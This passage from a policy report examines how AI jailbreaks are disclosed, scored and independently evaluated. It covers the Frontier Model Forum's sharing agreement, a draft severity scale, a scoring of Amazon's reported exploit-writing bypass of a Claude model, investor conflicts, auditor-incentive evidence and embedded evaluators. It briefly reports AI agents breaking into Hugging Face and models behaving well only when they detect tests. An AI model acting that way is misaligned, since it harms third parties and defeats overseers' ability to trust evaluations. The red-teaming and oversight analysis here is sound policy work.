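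Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across disciplines, although its own Project Zero sets software makers a deadline for fixing flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's argument because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

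### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In June 2026, Amazon and Anthropic already had a private channel for jailbreaks through their membership in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support. The other members are Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the June testimony of the forum's executive director, Meserole (2026). The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities in advanced AI.

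The agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures through a system designed to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. A cloud investor could therefore warn several labs at once without negotiating a new contract with each.

But sharing is voluntary, and the update mentions no deadline for reporting a flaw or fixing one. It also gives no figures on how often members share, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish. The update described sharing with companies outside the Forum as a future pilot, so members might not have told SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that affected its models.

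The agreement doesn't include governments either. A lab may choose to brief officials on early test results, but the Frontier Model Forum (2026) said in a May paper that companies needed clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information. A month later Amazon took its finding to the White House and the Treasury. There is no public evidence that it also used the Forum.

### A scale for severity

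In June, Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it published an early draft in July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

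The draft scores a cyber jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
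- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum of the scores sets a level from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Otherwise, the people scoring can raise the calculated level, for example if the lab has no quick fix or the model has revealed a critical flaw in common software, but they cannot lower it.

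The Forum has since released a fuller version under its own name. Kumari, in *Explained*, reported on 9 November 2026 that the Forum had released version 1.0 of a framework with nearly the same criteria and would take comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The new version scores each criterion from 0 to 3. A 3 for capability gain means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards.

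No company or government is publicly known to have adopted version 1.0, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. Anthropic has said only that it proposes to use its own framework to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms their severity.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

Amazon's report is not public, so the table's assessments against Anthropic's criteria are based only on what the companies, outside experts and the press have published about the report.

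| Criterion | Published facts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Anthropic says weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the one exploit | 0 if Anthropic's retest is right and covers everything the technique can do; nobody independent has confirmed either |
| Breadth | The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote exploit code for one | Probably above 0; the number of vulnerability types is unknown |
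| Ease of weaponization | The prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", but Katie Moussouris wrote that part of the process was manual | Cannot be scored |
| Discoverability | Amazon found the technique within two days in the public version of the model, and the press later described it | High once the press had described it; uncertain on 11 June |

The wording of the prompt comes from Techzine, which presents it as reported rather than confirmed. If the wording is accurate, the technique took almost no skill with AI models, which would raise its score for discoverability and perhaps for ease of weaponization.

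Capability gain determines the score. If Anthropic is right, the finding is CJS-0 whatever the other rows show. But Anthropic has not published a test of the technique on harder targets. Until someone publishes one, CJS-0 is the best-supported score for what Fable 5 produced, and the technique has no reliable score.

The exercise also exposes a gap in the draft's definition of discoverability. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. An easily found technique that Amazon had kept confidential could therefore have scored 0, even though any attacker might have found it the next day.

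### Should the labs write their own scale?

The companies drafting the scale sell the models it will score, so they benefit from low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that labs like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. This gives labs a reason to play down successful jailbreaks. Techzine accused Anthropic of trying to write the rules for the whole industry and warned that this could lead to regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. Anthropic also proposed its criteria while defending itself over a finding that, on Anthropic's own evidence, scores zero under them.

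That doesn't show that Anthropic chose the criteria to clear itself. About 100 security professionals had already argued in June that other models could do similar work, and a government deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know whether withdrawing it would take anything away from attackers. The labs and their partners also have expertise and access that outsiders lack. If they publish clear criteria, outsiders can challenge a particular score, which is harder when each lab uses a private standard.

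I would not put much weight on rivalry to keep the drafters honest, because a lenient scale would help all of them. Techzine noticed that OpenAI was missing from the partners named when Anthropic announced the work, but OpenAI belongs to the Forum, which published the later version. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also benefit as shareholders and resellers when a jailbreak of Claude got a low score.

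Measuring capability gain against other models has a more serious problem. Suppose jailbreaks of three labs' models all give the same dangerous help. Each lab could score the jailbreak of its own model as zero because attackers can get that help from the other two, and none would have an urgent reason to fix anything. The Forum partly answers this by saying a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that companies should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

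The bug-bounty programme 0DIN uses a different scale, which treats the spread of a flaw as a reason for concern. The formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives up to 4 of 10 points for the share of vendors and models that a technique affects. Anthropic's breadth criterion counts tasks and targets but not labs. Recording the number of affected labs, even without changing the score, would show when a flaw that scores zero at each of several labs is a problem they share.

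Who does the scoring probably matters more than how the criteria are worded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals against a lab's score. The lab could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and the decision would be counted in published statistics. In the longer term, they want a separate clearinghouse to do the scoring. This would answer most of the objection while still letting the labs help draft the criteria.

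### A procedure for a cloud investor

A cloud investor could combine these practices into a rule that it publishes before it finds a flaw. The rule should cover the investor's own models as well as those of the labs it invests in. The time limits below are judgements, and the investor and the lab could reasonably choose others.

1. **Record the finding.** The security team writes down the model version, the platform, the exact prompts and settings, and how many attempts succeeded. It notes whether it used any access that ordinary customers lack. It tries the same requests on weaker models and on its own, and gives a dated estimate of the severity with its reasons.
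2. **Tell the lab the same day.** The team sends the full evidence through the lab's reporting channel, even if an executive also telephones, so that both companies have a record of the time. It asks for an acknowledgement within 24 hours, which is realistic for a lab like Anthropic that has promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main channels. If the technique works on other labs' models, those labs get the evidence too.
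3. **Start the clock.** The lab has 7 days to contain a severe jailbreak and 30 days to fix a lesser one. Containment might mean a stricter classifier or a pause in access. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the export order, so 30 days is not unreasonable. If the two companies disagree about the severity, they ask CERT/CC or CAISI to reproduce the result, and the shorter deadline applies in the meantime.
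4. **Check the fix and publish.** The investor repeats its tests and reports the new success rate to the lab. The two then publish a general description without the working prompts. If the lab misses the deadline, the investor sends the evidence to the government and publishes only what users need to protect themselves.

The investor should go to the government before a fix exists only if there is good evidence that attackers are already using a severe jailbreak, if the lab doesn't acknowledge a severe flaw or refuses to contain it, or if hospitals, banks or power companies need a warning to defend themselves. If officials ask directly what it has found, it should answer truthfully.

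In each case the investor should give the lab the same written evidence as any other recipient, at the same time, unless the law forbids it. Within government, the investor should first tell a body that can test the claim, such as CAISI, because a cabinet secretary can act on the claim but can't easily check it.

Seven days could be too long for a very capable model. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks itself, so the investor can ask it to confirm that it has done so, and notify them directly if no confirmation arrives within a day or two.

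Based on the public evidence, Amazon's call on 11 June met none of these conditions, unless officials had already asked Amazon for its view of Fable 5.

A cloud investor should attach a one-page declaration of interests to every report it makes to the lab or to a government. Amazon's would give the size of its stake in Anthropic, with and without the unconverted notes, and the size of Anthropic's commitment to buy computing from Amazon. It would also list Amazon's fees from selling Claude on Bedrock, its own Nova models, its stake in OpenAI, and any negotiations with the lab or the government that the report might affect.

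On the same page, the investor should state whether it wants the recipient to fix the flaw, pause the model, warn certain companies or just be aware of the problem. If Amazon had put that in writing on 11 June, people would not still be guessing whether Jassy wanted Fable 5 taken offline.

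## Which changes to the investor's role would reduce the conflict?

A published procedure and a declaration of interests would make a cloud investor's warning easier to judge, but the investor would still own part of the lab, sell its model and compete with it. Reducing the conflict itself means changing who handles a finding inside the investor, what ties the investor has to the lab, or who does the testing.

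### Information barriers

Investment banks keep the analysts who rate a company's shares apart from the bankers who want that company's business. Compliance staff supervise and record contact between the two groups. A cloud investor could similarly keep the security staff who test a lab's models apart from both the staff who manage its stake in the lab and the teams that build the cloud company's own models.

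The barrier would have to block information in both directions. Test results should not reach people who could use them to trade the lab's shares or win over its customers. The testers should not hear about planned share purchases or sales targets for rival models, because knowing about them could affect how serious a flaw seems. If a jailbreak of Claude also worked on Nova, the Nova team would need to know, so the testers would have to try it on Nova themselves and pass on only that result.

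METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, already has an information barrier around some of its work at Anthropic. Six of its staff have access to the lab's internal systems, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see those six people's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A barrier around six people is much easier to maintain than one within a company of Amazon's size.

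A barrier would require a cloud investor to add staff, accept some delay, and give up part of what it hoped to gain from the deal. FTC staff found that cloud providers valued what their engineers learned from the labs. A strict barrier would stop an engineer who had helped fine-tune Claude from moving straight to work on Nova.

A barrier would have changed little in June 2026, because all these teams answer to Andy Jassy, and he took the finding to the government himself. There is no public evidence that Amazon's investment staff or model builders influenced the warning. A barrier would have let Amazon offer some proof that they hadn't.

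### Recusal and declared interests

Recusal means someone with an interest in a decision leaves it to others. Judges do this when they own shares in a company that is a party to a case before them, and directors often leave the room when the board votes on a deal that would benefit them personally.

Almost everyone at Amazon has a conflict of interest. Jassy, the chief executive, is responsible for the Anthropic stake, the cloud business and Nova, and the head of security ultimately answers to him. Still, a head of security who follows a published rule has fewer reasons to slant a report than a chief executive who must also consider the share price and relations with the White House. The head of security could report to a committee of independent directors, and the chief executive could agree in advance not to discuss flaws in partners' or rivals' models with officials.

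The drawback is that officials may take a security chief's call less seriously in a real emergency. In June, though, recusal might have changed more than any other step Amazon could have taken alone. Under this rule, Jassy would have left the bypass to the security team, which would have sent written evidence to Anthropic and, if necessary, to CAISI. The government might still have acted, because other companies had called too.

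Declaring interests with every safety report is cheaper but reduces the conflict less. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, OpenAI proposed in September that labs and their assessors should disclose conflicts too. A declaration would take a lawyer a few hours, but it might reveal a negotiation the company wanted to keep private.

In June the officials already knew that Amazon was Anthropic's partner, and David Sacks treated this as a reason to trust the warning. A declaration would also have drawn his attention to Amazon's competing models. That might have prompted someone to ask for an independent test, but officials still would not have known how far to discount what Amazon said.

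### Boards, stakes and exclusive deals

Microsoft gave up its observer's seat at OpenAI in 2024 but continued to meet OpenAI regularly. Removing an observer therefore keeps an investor out of board discussions but doesn't stop it from learning about the lab in other ways. It also has a downside for safety, because an observer can tell the directors things the chief executive has left out. Nobody from Amazon sat on Anthropic's board in June, and Amazon is not known to have had an observer there, so banning investors from board meetings would probably have changed nothing at Anthropic.

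Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The government doesn't have to prove that the overlap caused harm. It is debatable whether the section covers board observers, because the text mentions only directors and officers.

The Act also makes an exception when the competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total sales. Amazon's sales are about $700 billion a year, so its threshold is about $14 billion. If Nova were the only Amazon product counted as competing with Claude, an Amazon executive might be able to join Anthropic's board legally even if Nova were a large business. Congress could remove the exception for AI labs with little disruption, since neither Amazon nor Google has a director on Anthropic's board now.

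Limiting the size of stakes would affect the companies much more. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggested that governments could restrict the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, partly through antitrust law. They also noted that many industries restrict what a platform's owner may do on it. A strict rule of this kind would make Amazon choose between selling Claude and selling Nova on Bedrock.

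A cap on stakes alone could backfire, because the investor in the earlier incentive example had a reason to exaggerate safety problems when its stake was very small. A cloud provider that sold a competing model and owned none of Anthropic would have no investment to lose by damaging the lab. A cap therefore makes most sense together with a limit on competing with the lab, but that limit would leave customers fewer models to choose from.

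Labs would also lose a source of money, though Anthropic needs it less than it did in 2023. Amazon could not sell its Anthropic shares quickly without pushing down the price.

Ending exclusive deals is easier, and Microsoft and OpenAI have already loosened theirs. A lab with several hosts depends less on the goodwill of each. But Anthropic was already selling Claude through three large clouds in June and still had to withdraw Fable 5 from all of them, because the government's order applied to the model wherever it ran.

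### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of these changes produces a tester with no stake in the result. Factories in India provide some of the best evidence on what happens when companies can't choose or pay their own testers.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant normally chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

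1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from money the researchers had raised. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the commonest type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At the old price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.
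3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings (a measure of how much they vary), and averaged the scores. A score of zero meant that the readings matched. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

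Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, the share of audits with such false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Changing incentives was enough to remove most of the false reporting in Gujarat, although Duflo and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved with a client.

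The plants responded too, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

The same team also arranged for government inspectors to visit some plants about four times a year instead of two. According to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

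Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts of the audit system together, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat checks do little if an auditor needs a reputation for leniency to be hired again. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

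### How far the result carries over to AI

AI labs also choose their outside testers. OpenAI, for example, has described coordinating outside assessments of GPT-5 on subjects such as deception and cyberattacks. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. An evaluator that upsets a lab may lose access to the lab's next model, so even an evaluator that takes no money from the lab has a reason to be lenient.

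Repeat checks should be easier in AI than in a factory, because a second tester can use the same version of the model with the same settings. Suppose an evaluator reports that a jailbreak works in 1% of attempts when the true rate is 5%. A repeat test of 200 independent attempts should produce about ten successes, rather than the two expected from the reported rate. The chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%, so a false report would be hard to defend.

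Deciding what to measure is much harder. Gujarat's auditors used standard methods and compared the results with legal limits, but nobody has set an equivalent limit for AI models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quoted Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as saying it was very difficult to ensure that researchers could learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, called evaluating systems with several interacting models "a mess". Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree because they used different methods, and paying them when they agree might only teach them to copy each other.

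An industrial plant or an AI model may also behave differently while it is being tested. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor would visit and could run their pollution filters that day. Some AI models can likewise behave well when they detect a test, and Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a model might fake good behaviour.

Random assignment would also achieve little if only two or three teams could do the work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the labs as relying on a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Money from a neutral pool could help more teams form, and a levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $33 million.

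Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its electricity disconnected. Better evaluations might produce more honest reports about AI, but labs might not act on those reports unless a government or large customers responded to them.

The most transferable part of the experiment is that the client neither chose nor paid the tester. The same rule could cover cloud investors' findings as well as the lab's. When anyone reports a severe jailbreak, a coordinator would randomly choose a team to test it from an approved list, excluding teams with ties to either company. A pooled fund would pay for the test, and a second team would repeat some of the work.

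In June, such a team could have run the test on harder software that Anthropic's retest left out. But the government acted within a day of Jassy's call, so the test would probably have come too late to prevent the order unless officials had agreed to wait. It could still have shortened the eighteen days of talks that followed.

### Embedded evaluators

The labs have chosen a different arrangement, in which outside testers work inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring such "embedded evaluators" into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

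Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both labs were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators asking for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

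Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, met much of that request. METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the content.

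METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described a three-level system in which evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table follows the account by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

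| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits on the work or its publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
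| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access was much less than Altman had promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He is right that these are narrow research projects rather than general oversight, though OpenAI describes them as a first phase.

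Evaluators also need staff to feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

An earlier investigation shows how evaluators' dependence on labs can affect a report without anyone falsifying it. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR and Redwood Research investigated. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that in making judgement calls about the report's wording and redactions, they had considered the risk of discouraging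 labs from inviting evaluators. An evaluator assigned by a third party would have less reason to worry about this risk.

Payment remains a problem too. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. The evaluators' letter opposes significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty's position is hard to reconcile with that requirement, and Amazon, as an investor, could never have met it.

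If METR's team had already been inside Anthropic in June, it could have read Amazon's research paper, repeated the tests with Mythos 5, and published a view that Anthropic could not veto. Officials would have had a better source than either company. But METR has access only to Anthropic, so its staff couldn't have seen how Amazon decided to contact the government, or looked for misuse in the Bedrock prompts that Amazon does not share with Anthropic. A similar team inside Amazon could do both, but no cloud investor is known to have invited one to examine how it handles flaws in a partner's models.

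### Audit laws and the White House accord

Altman's promise has no legal force. Under Illinois's audit law, SB 315, the lab does not decide whether to have an audit. That makes it harder for a lab to cancel an inconvenient review, but Gujarat's experience suggests that a legal requirement is not enough if the company under review still picks and pays the auditor. Gujarat's courts had required audits since 1996, and almost a third of them still gave false readings.

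California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. Customers and officials can use a registry to see who does this work, and auditors could be drawn from it at random. A registry doesn't change auditors' incentives by itself. Gujarat already certified its auditors and could remove dishonest ones, but it did few repeat checks and so rarely had the evidence to remove anyone.

Neither approach would have made much difference in June. Amazon found the bypass within two days of the release, much sooner than a scheduled audit could have responded, and audits of a lab do not cover its investors' conduct.

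The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page document that includes a promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement and does not explain how the reviews should work. Of the three cloud investors, NPR's list of signatories includes Google but not Amazon or Microsoft. Google's promise covers its own AI systems, not its conduct as a shareholder in Anthropic.

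### Could cloud providers oversee the labs?

Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud providers more responsibility. Governments struggle to check what labs tell them, they argued, while the company that runs the data centre already knows a good deal. In their scheme, a provider would have four tasks:

- **Security**, which means protecting model weights and other secrets from theft.
- **Record keeping**, such as noting which customers use very large amounts of computing.
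- **Verification**, which means checking a lab's identity and some of its claims.
- **Enforcement**, which could mean cutting off a lab that breaks the rules.

Banks already do similar work when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Much of the information would come from billing records. A provider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, how long the customer uses them, and the share of their capacity in use. For example, 40,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 34% of capacity, would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 85 days. The provider could tell the state, without reading any of the lab's code, that the lab had probably crossed the threshold.

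Billing records can't show whether a model is safe. To check that a lab had run a particular safety test, the provider would need access to the lab's code and data, or hardware that could prove the result without revealing them. Heim and colleagues thought such hardware was promising, but in 2024 it still needed development. One provider's records are also incomplete when a lab splits its work among several providers, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google and others. Providers would have to pool some of their records, which raises privacy and competition problems.

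The scheme built on a 2023 Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it would now need a new legal basis. It would also be expensive to supervise, because governments would have to inspect the cloud providers as well as the labs.

Heim and colleagues recognised that ownership could undermine the scheme, because a provider and a lab with close financial ties both profit from rapid progress and so have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggested extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and eventually rules like those for banks, which would make a provider's licence or its access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

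Amazon's report in June about a lab it partly owned differs from the reports this scheme might require, so it doesn't necessarily contradict that warning. Amazon volunteered a finding about a model already on sale, whereas a provider under this scheme might have to report that its biggest customer had started an illegal training run. Stopping the run would immediately reduce the provider's cloud revenue and the value of its shares. Amazon's public warning is also only one case, so it can't show how often investors keep such problems to themselves.

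A provider with a stake in a lab could still credibly record facts that others can check. An inspector can compare its figures with chip deliveries, electricity use and the lab's own bills. The provider would be much less credible in judging whether a model is dangerous or whether a lab should lose access to computing. A neutral provider would be better, but Anthropic would have trouble finding one because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of it, and SpaceXAI, another large supplier, builds rival models.

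Cloud oversight would not have helped settle the June dispute, which was about what Fable 5 could do, not how much computing Anthropic had used to train it. Amazon might also have been able to switch off a competitor's model based on its own test if the law had made it an enforcer. An investor should therefore be allowed to enforce the law only when ordered to by a public authority that has checked the evidence.

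### Are governments more neutral?

A government owns no shares in most labs, and it can require things that a nonprofit can only request. But in the same year, the US government was Anthropic's customer, a tester of its models and its opponent in a dispute over military use. According to aicentral, the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after that dispute. Bove wrote that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts and that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed its stock market listing. Officials with that history could find evidence of a danger in Claude more convincing than the same evidence about another lab's model.

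The pressure can also work the other way, because an agency that depends on a model, or wants American labs to stay ahead of China's, may prefer not to find a serious flaw in it. CAISI also needs the labs' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's testing agreements with the American and British government bodies as voluntary, and Anthropic has promised computing capacity and staff for joint research with CAISI. This support makes better tests possible, but CAISI could lose it if the labs object to its findings.

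The most useful change would be to separate the officials who test a model from those who can restrict it. A law could require CAISI, or another technical body, to reproduce a reported flaw before the government takes a model off the market, with an exception of a few days for emergencies. The body would then publish a summary without the working prompts. CAISI would need more independence to do this, because it belongs to the department whose secretary signed the June order.

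A second government could repeat the test, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Britain's AI Security Institute had already found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and had no part in the American dispute. But it is not entirely independent of Washington. The Trump administration had blocked American labs from giving it early access to their models until the autumn, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. Scientists from 34 countries have since called for a new body to set industry-wide safeguards and keep a register of serious incidents. The body would take years to create, and its member governments would bring their own interests.

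In June, a rule of this kind would have given CAISI a few days to test Amazon's method, including on harder software. If the method had produced nothing that Haiku 4.5 couldn't also produce, Howard Lutnick would have had to explain in public why he was restricting the model anyway.
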